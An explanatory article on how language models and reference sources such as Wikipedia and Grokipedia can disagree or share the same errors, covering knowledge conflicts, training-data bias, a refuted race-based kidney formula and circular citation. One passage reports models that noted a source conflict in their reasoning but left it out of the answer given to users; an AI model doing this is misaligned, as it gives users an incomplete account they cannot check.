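# When a language model and its sources disagree, or share the same error: what conflict detection can and cannot show

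## Two bodies of knowledge and the four ways they can stand

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them factual questions every day, and some of the answers are wrong. The usual way to catch these errors is to compare the answer with a source outside the model, such as an encyclopedia, search results or a database. The comparison involves two bodies of knowledge, one inside the model and one outside it, and either can contain mistakes. How much it reveals depends on whether the mistakes are in one of them or both.

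### Inside the model and outside it

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of its training. Developers collect an enormous quantity of text and have the model repeatedly predict the next piece of it. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next piece more probable. Nobody enters facts one by one. If the text names Canberra as the capital of Australia often enough, the model becomes more likely to answer "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital.

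Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, lists the usual sources of training data: pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages, plus computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Most companies keep the exact mix private. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, gives its mix in full. It contains about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and 76.1% of it is Common Crawl web pages. Collection has to stop at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025 with a cutoff of September 30, 2024, so at release its training data contained nothing about the previous ten months.

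*Trained knowledge* is whatever a model can state from its weights alone. Researchers call it parametric knowledge because the weights are the model's parameters. A simple way to measure it is to ask the model a question with no documents attached.

A *reference corpus* is a body of text or data that people check a model's answers against, or that the answers draw on. Encyclopedias and web indexes are examples, and so is the answer key to a test. The grader who applies the key, however, is now often a second language model. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) points out that such a grader has its own trained knowledge, which may conflict with the key it is supposed to apply.

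A source is called a "reference" because of how it is used, which doesn't guarantee its quality. Medical regulators have faced the same problem. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. If a manufacturer compares its new test with anything less, the FDA wants the result reported as agreement rather than accuracy. Most encyclopedias and search indexes fall short of this kind of standard.

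Two common arrangements combine a model's trained knowledge with a reference corpus. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, software searches the corpus for the passages most relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Both the passages and the model's weights shape the answer, so the user usually cannot tell which of them a given sentence came from. In a fact-checking pipeline, the model answers first. Software then splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.

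Both arrangements tend to treat the corpus as the better authority. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) recalls a result of this from May 2024, when a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. The model's trained knowledge was better than the pages, but users couldn't tell that from the answers.

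### Bias and random error

Every large body of text contains mistakes, but many of them cancel out. If some pages date a battle a year too early and others a year too late, a reader who consults enough pages will get the date right. *Bias* is an error or omission that leans in one direction, so adding more of the same data does not cancel it. Examples include prejudice about groups of people and a wrong date that a thousand websites copied from the same obituary.

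In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared several surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with the official count of doses. One survey recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of home addresses, was off by about 4 points. The Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, which accounts for part of its error.

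The arithmetic behind this is short. For an average over *n* responses,

expected squared error = bias² + σ²/*n*

where σ measures how much individual answers vary (about 0.5 for a yes/no question that splits the population roughly in half). More responses shrink the second term and leave the first alone. With 250,000 responses the random part of the error is about a tenth of a percentage point, and the 17 points of bias are all still there. A properly random sample of nine people would have a typical error of 0.5/√9, which is also about 17 points. So Bradley and colleagues could conclude that a survey of a quarter of a million people may be no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

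Pretraining text is much more like the Facebook survey than like the panel. Developers use the text available on the web, and training on 6 trillion tokens doesn't protect a model from a mistake that most of the web repeats.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between trained knowledge and a source, between two sources, or between two answers from the same model. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into these three types, and *Memory vs. Context* (2026) still uses this scheme.

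The most visible conflicts in RAG are between the model and a source, known as context-memory conflicts. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. A retrieved page correctly lists Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024, but the model learned Andy Jassy from older text. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts to two causes: either the world has changed since the knowledge cutoff, or the page contains misinformation, as in the glue example. A program that compares the model with the page will find a contradiction in both cases, but the page is the better choice when the facts have changed, and the model is the better choice when the page is false.

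Inter-context conflict is disagreement between sources, so it can occur without a model. For example, a search for the country that has won the most men's football World Cups might return one page that names Germany and another that names Brazil, with five titles. In the dataset behind *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Google Search returned conflicting pages for about 25% of unambiguous questions, and those questions had 2.47 distinct answers on average.

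A model can also conflict with itself, which researchers call intra-memory conflict. A user who asks who invented the radio might get Marconi in English and Popov in Russian. Liu and Roth cite several studies in which models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in different languages. Rewording a question within one language can have the same effect. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) attributes this to contradictions in the training data, with the phrasing of the question determining which version the model gives.

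Sources can conflict even when they are all correct. A question about George Washington's occupation, for example, could turn up one page about the first US president and another about a jazz trombonist born in 1907, because the question doesn't specify which man it means. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists six types of conflict between sources. Misinformation is only one of them, and others come from ambiguity, differences of perspective, or pages written at different times.

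### Detecting, resolving and surfacing

Suppose a model gives 1912 as a composer's year of birth and an encyclopedia gives 1921. *Conflict detection* is finding that the two statements cannot both be true, which a program can do without any information about the composer. *Resolving* the conflict is deciding which year to believe, which takes further evidence. *Surfacing* it is showing the user that the model and the encyclopedia disagree, and which year each gives, without deciding between them.

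A system can do any one of these and fail at the others. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested models on prompts that all contained a conflict between a document and the model's trained knowledge, and only about a third of the responses flagged it. Gemini and two openly downloadable models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, the working text that precedes an answer, than in the explanation meant for the user, so they sometimes detected a conflict without surfacing it. The most common pattern was "silent adoption", where the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict anywhere. In "flagged adoption", the response mentions the conflict but still follows the document.

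Flagged adoption is easy to mistake for surfacing, but the labelling scheme in *Hidden Commitment* (2026) separates them. It distinguishes answers that simply pick a side, answers that show the contradiction but lean one way, and answers that show the contradiction and leave it open. Only the last kind counts as surfacing in the strict sense.

Detecting a conflict also does not resolve it. In tests for *ConflictScore* (2026), a program found conflicts between a model's answers and the retrieved documents, and the model then rewrote its answers using that feedback. The rewriting corrected some wrong answers but introduced errors into some right ones, particularly where misleading pages outnumbered good ones.

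### The four cases

Take a question that has one true answer, yes or no, and suppose that the model and the reference both answer it. Either can be right or wrong, so there are four cases: both right, both wrong, only the model right, only the reference right. Researchers who build RAG systems already sort their test questions roughly like this. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses exactly these four cases. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) uses a near relative, asking whether the model can answer unaided and whether the retrieved text contains the answer. (A text can lack the right answer without offering a wrong one, so the two grids do not quite coincide.)

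A model might be right on 80% of 1,000 such questions, and a reference on 90%. If we assume for the moment that their errors are independent, meaning that the model is as accurate on the questions the reference gets wrong as on the rest, we can multiply these rates to get the share of questions in each case. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the questions, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, only the model is right on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, and only the reference is right on 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

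| | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| **Model wrong** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Filling in this table requires the true answers. Someone with only the model and the reference sees only the totals, 740 agreements (720 + 20) and 260 conflicts (80 + 180).

In each of the 260 conflicts, the comparison shows that one side answered yes and the other no, but not which was wrong. The reference is right in 180 of them and the model in 80, but we know this only from the accuracies assumed at the start. The totals don't show which source is more accurate either. If the model were right on 90% of the questions and the reference on 80%, there would still be 740 agreements and 260 conflicts. Two sources that were each right on just under 85% would also produce these totals. The FDA makes the same point about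 diagnostic tests. Poor agreement with an older test may mean that the new one is worse or that it is better, and there is "no statistical solution" for telling which. Pham Van and Tran reach a similar conclusion for language models, that measuring how far the two sides diverge shows that a conflict has occurred but not how to resolve it.

In the 20 joint errors, the model and the reference give the same wrong answer, so the check records a match and the answer passes as confirmed. This is *false agreement*, in which two checkers both accept the same false claim. Resolving the conflicts more carefully does not catch these errors. If a faultless expert ruled on all 260 conflicts and someone corrected whichever side was wrong, the model and the reference would agree on all 1,000 questions, but 20 of the answers would still be wrong. Statisticians call this procedure discrepant resolution. The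 FDA advises against using it to estimate a test's accuracy and asks investigators to also verify at least some of the cases where the tests agree.

The yes/no format makes errors slightly harder to detect in this example than in practice, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question must be the same. If the question asks for a year, a model and an encyclopedia can both be wrong and still disagree, so the conflict can be detected. But if both took the year from the same bad source, they will give the same wrong answer and there will be no conflict to detect.

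In the example, twenty cases in a thousand are joint errors because the two sets of errors overlap only by chance. When the errors have a common origin, joint errors become more common and conflicts, which are the only warning of an error, become rarer.

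## How skewed training text becomes a model's belief

Such errors often originate in the published text that models learn from. A mistake that recurs there can end up in a model's weights, and from the outside it looks like anything else the model has learned. The process starts when developers decide which text to collect and which to discard.

### What goes into a corpus

Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, is about three-quarters web pages. *SwaFlow* (2026), which used the same corpus to train other models, lists the rest as text from scientific PDFs (13.57%), computer code (6.89%), mathematics pages and research papers (3.42%) and English Wikipedia (0.04%). By its count, the corpus has about 1,800 tokens of web pages for each token that comes directly from Wikipedia.

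*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research on who wrote the pages in C4, an older corpus that Google made by cleaning up part of Common Crawl. The English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia articles, patents and American news sites such as the *New York Times*, and most of its documents date from after 2011. A multilingual version covers 101 languages, but it has too little text in many of them, and its text in the smaller languages is much noisier than the English.

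Developers then filter the crawl. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method since 2024. A large language model scores a sample of pages for educational value, a small program learns to imitate those scores, and developers keep the pages that score above a threshold. This method favours pages about education, history and science over pages about entertainment, business and travel. Three of the best-known filtering systems handle only English. An older method keeps pages that a model trained on Wikipedia can easily predict, so it lets fluent nonsense through and penalises conversation and other text unlike an encyclopedia.

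*Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammatical rules, appeared in as few as 0.007% of the documents in a corpus. Most of the 16 filters tested were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American Language, especially when the text came from social media or song lyrics.

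Even if every page in a corpus like this were accurate, the corpus could still be biased by what it leaves out. Some of its pages are also inaccurate, and what the model learns from them depends largely on how often they repeat the same claim.

### Repetition

Suppose a composer was born in 1921, but 90 of the 100 pages that give a birth year say 1912. During pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If *q* is the probability it gives to 1912, and the rest goes to 1921, the average penalty over the 100 pages is

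−0.9 log *q* − 0.1 log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest at *q* = 0.9. The model does best by matching the frequencies in the text, and the true year doesn't enter into the calculation. If the software then always outputs the most probable answer, the model will say 1912 every time. A majority of 60 pages would have had the same effect.

Real text is messier than this, but how often a fact appears is still a good predictor of whether a model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a strong relationship between frequency and recall across languages, which emerged early in training. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 700 sentences from model answers by hand. Only 24% of sentences were correct when their subject and object never appeared near each other in a reference corpus, compared with 81% when the two appeared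 together at least 20 times.

This is only a correlation, and well-known facts differ from obscure ones in other ways. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of exposure. It used 100 invented people, paired so that one was the right answer to a question and the other a tempting wrong one, with 40 training sentences for each person. The experimenters varied the imbalance in exposure to the two people's facts in five steps and trained existing models further on the resulting text. Greater imbalance shifted the model's preference in the expected direction in all nine runs, but the average effect was about ten times larger in Ministral than in Llama.

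None of this excludes the possibility that true statements have some advantage of their own. They fit together, and a model might find them easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type. Krestnikov then measured

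share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every wrong solution the generator could produce)

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%, or 20% in a variant of the corpus with four random errors for each correct solution.

| Wrong solutions in the training text | Model size (parameters) | Share from frequency alone | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random error per problem | 86 million | 50% | 59.0% |
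| Four random errors per problem | 86 million | 20% | 36.1% |
| One consistent false rule | 86 million | 50% | 48.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 3.08 billion | 50% | 49.3% |

Correct solutions had an advantage over random errors, even when the errors outnumbered them, but none over a consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they favoured it in 90%. True statements had no advantage over consistent errors in ordinary prose either. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made false versions with a fixed set of substitutions, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of true and false paragraphs favoured the true one slightly less than half the time.

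The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first step of a derivation. Correct solutions beat it modestly, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models are also tiny by current standards. Still, one would expect this pattern from the distinction between bias and random error, because scattered mistakes spread probability across many wrong answers, while copies of the same mistake all add probability to one.

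### What nobody wrote down

In Fan and colleagues' audit, the models wrote some sentences that paired a subject and object that never appeared together in the corpus. About three-quarters of those sentences were wrong, so a gap in the corpus does not reliably lead a model to abstain.

A gap also makes the model easier to mislead. *Memory vs. Context* gave 31 models prompts containing a false statement, such as "the capital of Poland is London", and then asked about the same fact. Small models almost always repeated false statements about who wrote a book. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name a single author even without a false statement in the prompt, so their answers don't show a strong tendency to trust the prompt over trained knowledge. Most of the models did know capitals and official languages, so on those questions trained knowledge competed with the prompt.

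Training text can also miss retractions, because copies of a retracted paper's original abstract often keep circulating without mentioning the retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models said that the article had not been retracted. A test on 34,070 sound articles produced only 28 false claims of retraction. The models almost always say that a paper has not been retracted, which is right for most papers but usually wrong for the retracted ones that a reader would need to know about.

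New knowledge has the same disadvantage as rare knowledge, because fewer people have had time to write about it. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical guidelines that the issuing organisation had since revised. Accuracy on the current version fell roughly linearly as revisions became more recent, with no sudden drop at each model's knowledge cutoff. Text about a revision can therefore be too scarce to make much difference, even if it predates the cutoff.

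### Two answers in one model

Old guidance stays online after new guidance appears, so a training corpus often contains both. A 2011 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, concluded that only larger trials could show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Its 2019 update concluded that they may reduce the risk slightly. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict. They also searched Dolma, a forerunner of Olmo 3's corpus, for the titles of Cochrane reviews and found older reviews mentioned more often than newer ones.

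Eight models gave the superseded verdict on 32% to 41% of these questions. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the old one about a third of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Guan and colleagues' test is more informative. Each of their 721 questions had one option from the current guideline, one from an outdated guideline, two plausible options from neither, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time, the outdated one 15.05%, and the other two wrong options 2.87% combined. If its errors were blind guesses, it would have picked the outdated option half as often as the other two combined. It picked the outdated option about five times as often, so the old guidance must still influence its answers.

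But models don't reliably give the old guidance even when asked for it explicitly. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question to that of the earlier guideline, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for the current one. Their answers also switched back and forth between neighbouring years with no sensible pattern.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens inside a model in such cases. They invented 2,000 people and wrote short biographies of them. 1,000 of these people had two biographies, identical except for the person's university or employer. The researchers trained two copies of each of four small models, one on all the biographies and one on a version with the contradictions removed. They then used a technique that reads a provisional prediction from each of a model's layers, the successive stages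 of its computation.

In GPT-2 XL, the two copies became steadily more certain of the next word until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy trained on consistent text continued towards complete certainty, while the other became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose towards 1, which is the value for an even split between two answers when entropy is measured in bits. The other three models showed the same pattern. Pham and colleagues found no component that specialises in settling such conflicts. Their results suggest that the two facts sit in separate circuits and interact only near the end of the computation.

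When two answers are almost equally likely, rewording the question can change which one the model gives. *Memory vs. Context* suggests how large this effect can be, although it tested trained knowledge against a false statement in the prompt, not against other trained knowledge. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. A user who asks only once may not know that another answer was almost as likely.

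### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and give answers that people or grading programs rate highly. This *post-training* can make a model more or less likely to give a memorised answer. *Memory vs. Context* compared models before and after this stage, again with a false statement in the prompt. Post-training made memorised answers 12.7 points less common on average in the Qwen3 family, but 20.9 points more common in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3.

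It can also improve accuracy directly. Fan and colleagues trained six models with a reward for getting the final answer right, plus a small reward or penalty for each sentence according to how often its subject and object appear together in a snapshot of Wikipedia. All six improved on all five factual tests. Qwen3-4B's average score, for example, rose from 28.6% to 33.2%. The models could not look anything up during these tests, so much of the gain probably came from better use of facts they had already stored.

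This would not correct a popular error, because the reward depends on how often a sentence's subject and object appear together. A sentence loses 0.2 points if they never do, loses 0.1 if they do so fewer than five times, and gains 0.1 if they do so 20 or more times. The program ignores the relation between them, so it scores "was born in" and "died in" the same. The model can therefore gain points for a false statement about two names that often appear together and lose points for a true one about names that rarely do. The separate reward for correct answers counteracts this only where the developers have a correct answer to compare with.

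Ordinary post-training does not systematically remove disproved claims from a model's weights. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the post-trained version of Olmo 3 confidently repeats a scientific claim that later work had overturned.

### A refuted kidney formula

Medicine provides an unusually clear example because the error is a number. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. GFR is difficult to measure, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces the history of the formulas. The first widely used one, from 1999, included a term for race, based on the claim that Black people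 have more muscle on average. If so, the same creatinine level would indicate healthier kidneys in a Black patient than in a white one. There was no good evidence for this claim, but later formulas kept the race term for two decades.

The 2009 version multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. This would raise an estimate of 55 to 64, above the usual cutoff of 60 for chronic kidney disease, which could delay the patient's diagnosis and treatment. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, kidney medicine had removed race by 2021. Some groups urge caution about removing race from medical formulas in general because it can help predict outcomes, but the biological case for including it was especially weak in the kidney formula.

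By then, two decades of papers, textbooks and online calculators had repeated the old formulas. An earlier study had already found that chatbots often recommended them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, set out to measure how large the race adjustment in the models' own estimates was. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate the GFR of each. They then fitted the answers to an equation with the same form as the medical formula:

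GFR = μ × min(*S*/α, 1)^β₁ × max(*S*/α, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ [if female] × ε [if Black]

Here *S* is the creatinine level and α is a fixed reference level for each sex. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so ordinary linear regression can find the other constants. The important one is ε, which will be 1 if a model ignores race.

For GPT-4, ε was 1.153, almost the same as in the 2009 formula, which doctors had abandoned. It was 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger adjustment than the formula's, and only 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 got the overall level wrong, with estimates averaging 111.7 compared with the formula's 97.4 for the same patients, so the models were not simply calculating the formula. Han and colleagues also found race adjustments in the models' estimates of lung function, where medical societies endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023.

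These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the measurement on the models of late 2026, so the current size of ε is unknown. Gemini largely avoided the error even in 2024, but its result doesn't show whether its training text or its post-training was responsible. The closest newer evidence is Guan and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 chose outdated guidance on about 15% of questions, but those questions covered medical guidelines in general.

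### What scale and filtering can remove

Some kinds of error do disappear as models grow and developers choose their data more carefully. In Krestnikov's main experiment, only the largest of four model sizes gave correct solutions an advantage over random errors. Larger models may also store rare facts better. *Memory vs. Context* found that most models held on to their trained knowledge more firmly for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this effect. Those two models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, perhaps enough to learn even the less common facts well. Alternatively, the researchers' estimate of word frequency may not have matched the models' training text.

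In Guan and colleagues' results, the small model Llama 3.1 8B chose one of the two unrelated wrong options 14.01% of the time, while the larger GPT-5 did so 2.87% of the time, about 80% less often. GPT-5 chose outdated recommendations only about 40% less often (15.05% against 25.29%). The two models differ in much more than size, but these results are what we would expect if scale reduces scattered errors more than errors that many documents share. In Krestnikov's experiments, increasing model size to 3 billion parameters did not help against a consistent false rule.

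Filters are good at removing spam and garbled pages, but a textbook chapter with the old kidney formula can pass because it looks like high-quality text. Idahl and colleagues point out that a page can score well for educational value and still contain outdated information. Their own, more detailed system gives each document 18 labels, including writing quality, commercial bias and how quickly the content will date, but none records whether the document's claims are true.

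Removing duplicates reduces repetition, but only where the wording is the same. In Dolma 3, one such procedure marks passages for removal in 14.3% of web documents, and these passages make up 1.63% of the text. If a hundred sites rewrite a mistaken press release or a piece of propaganda in their own words, a search for identical strings will miss the repetition.

Developers can look for a specific error once someone has noticed it, but fixing it can still be difficult. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had read across two columns and joined unrelated words. The term later appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When given the surrounding text,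 GPT-2 did not produce the term, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The larger, later models were worse, most likely because they had trained on Common Crawl pages that contained the phrase. A keyword filter could remove those pages, but it would also remove every article that explains the mistake.

Omissions are even harder to fix, because a filter can only choose among existing documents. Collecting more text helps if the missing fact is on a web page the crawl missed, but if nobody has published the fact, a larger crawl will only add more pages that omit it.

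## How the same error reaches the reference works

When web pages get a fact wrong or leave it out, checking an encyclopedia helps only if its writers used sources other than the pages the model learned from. Sometimes they used the same pages, and sometimes the model learned from the encyclopedia itself.

### Wikipedia's three roles

Wikipedia's own articles are a tiny part of a training corpus like Olmo 3's, but anyone may republish them, so the corpus's web pages also contain copies and paraphrases. Chatbots that can search the web use Wikipedia again when they answer. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite Ahrefs, a company that tracks search results, which counted roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia across AI systems.

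Researchers also take answer keys from Wikipedia. For *Natural Questions* (2019), a team at Google collected questions people had typed into its search engine, and annotators looked for each answer on a Wikipedia page. For *FEVER* (2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, then judged the claims against Wikipedia. *FActScore* (2023) splits model-written biographies into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia.

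Suppose Wikipedia gave a composer's year of birth as 1912 when the right year was 1921. A model could learn 1912 in pretraining, find it again on the retrieved page, and be marked correct by an answer key based on the same article. The three apparent confirmations would all come from that one article. A model that had learned 1921 from a better source would be marked wrong. Another Wikipedia article might give the right year, but none of the three checks involves looking for it.

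Some of Wikipedia's errors lean in one direction because its coverage depends on who writes it and what those people are allowed to cite. This makes them matter more than a few scattered errors would. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises earlier research on both influences. Wikipedia's editors are predominantly young, white, male and Western, and people from the same groups often wrote the works they cite. One analysis found that Wikipedia's articles tend to describe public figures on the right somewhat more negatively than those on the left. Other work found that frequently revised articles show less bias, so editors seem to correct one another when enough of them are paying attention.

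Wikipedia's sourcing rules matter as much as its editors. They forbid original research, so someone who knows a fact first-hand can't add it until somebody, often a journalist, publishes it. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that 40 of the 100 sites Wikipedia cites most are mainstream news outlets and only two are academic.

In May 2018 a Wikipedia reviewer rejected a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland because it didn't show enough coverage in independent published sources. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics that October. Before then, a language model would probably have contained little information about her for the same reason that Wikipedia had no article, so checking the model against Wikipedia would not have revealed the gap.

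### Circular citation

In 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made up the name as a joke. British newspapers picked it up over the next few years, and the Wikipedia article then cited a newspaper as the source for the name (Randall, *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*, *The New Yorker*, 2014).

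This is circular citation. An unsourced claim enters a reference work, a journalist repeats it without mentioning where it came from, and an editor later adds the journalist's article as a footnote. After that the claim has a respectable source, and a reader who follows the footnote will find that the two texts agree. Each newspaper article is also one more page for a web crawl to collect, so the repetition that convinces the editor can also teach the model. (By the end of the coati story people really were using the name, so the false claim had become more or less true. A wrong year of birth doesn't improve in this way.)

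Language models can shorten the loop. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia launched in October 2025 by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose language model Grok writes the entries. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 footnotes in it that link to conversations between Grok and users of Musk's social network X. One is in the entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, for the claim that the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal damaged public trust in Belgian institutions. The footnote links to a conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok included that claim in a long answer and described its findings as "some solid, some speculative".

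The claim about public trust may well be correct, but the footnote adds no evidence because Grok wrote both the entry and the text it cites. In the coati case, by contrast, the newspapers could have checked the claim with a zoologist.

### An encyclopedia written by a model

Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 entries, many of which came from Wikipedia. Its entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal repeats the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996" from Wikipedia's article without crediting Wikipedia. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than shared correct facts, which two careful writers could have found separately.

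To measure the overlap, Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 entries, 99.8% of the total, and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. They cut the texts into overlapping 250-token pieces and ran them through an *embedder*, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1 on their similarity measure. The 56% of entries that credit Wikipedia averaged 0.90, and the rest 0.77.

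In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) looked for Grokipedia versions of the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles, found 17,790, and compared each pair on eight measures of wording, meaning and style. The Grokipedia entries fell into two groups, close copies and substantial rewrites. Extensive rewrites made up 66% of the entries, according to Trinity College Dublin's summary of the published version, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026).

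This is consistent with the finding that more than half of Grokipedia's entries credit Wikipedia, because the most-edited articles are an unusual sample. Many of them cover contentious subjects, where xAI seems to have concentrated its rewriting. Among 2,056 entries on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lack the credit, compared with 44% of all entries.

A Grokipedia entry copied from Wikipedia provides almost no second opinion on the Wikipedia article. The footnotes don't show the copying, because Grokipedia cites Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, about once in every 100,000 citations. A program that treated the two encyclopedias as separate sources would count the copied article twice.

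The rewritten entries are more independent of Wikipedia, but they cite worse sources on average. Triedman and Mantzarlis rated the cited sites using Wikipedia editors' recorded verdicts on 880 sites and a separate set of scores from 0 to 1 that combines the judgements of several outside groups of experts.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
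| Citations to sites they consider generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one site they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, counting only entries that don't credit Wikipedia, and their Wikipedia counterparts | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more on the outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Wikipedia's own list is biased in Wikipedia's favor here, since its editors try to follow the list and Grok doesn't have to. The outside scores avoid that bias and show a smaller gap in the same direction. Neither covers most of the citations. The table also leaves out a strength of Grokipedia: 19 of its 100 most-cited sites are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

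Triedman and Mantzarlis found almost twice as many citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, while Yasseri and Mohammadi found fewer references per word. Both findings can be true because Grokipedia's entries are so long. An entry with twice the references and four times the text has half as many references per word, so a reader is less likely to find a source for any particular sentence.

None of these figures measures accuracy, and the evidence on accuracy is mostly individual cases. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked what Grokipedia had written about him. One entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Another, about the right man, was labelled "fact-checked by Grok" but contained 32 errors in 5,600 words. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him has no errors, and Grokipedia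 had borrowed heavily from it, so the mistakes must have come in with the added material. Only seven of the 32 were inventions with no apparent source.

Other errors came from Grok's sources. Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, traced several inaccuracies to bad sources that the model had accepted, even where other sources contradicted them. DiResta describes a similar case in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. The original entry about her stated that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The claim was false, but it had already circulated elsewhere, and the entry cited a source for it.

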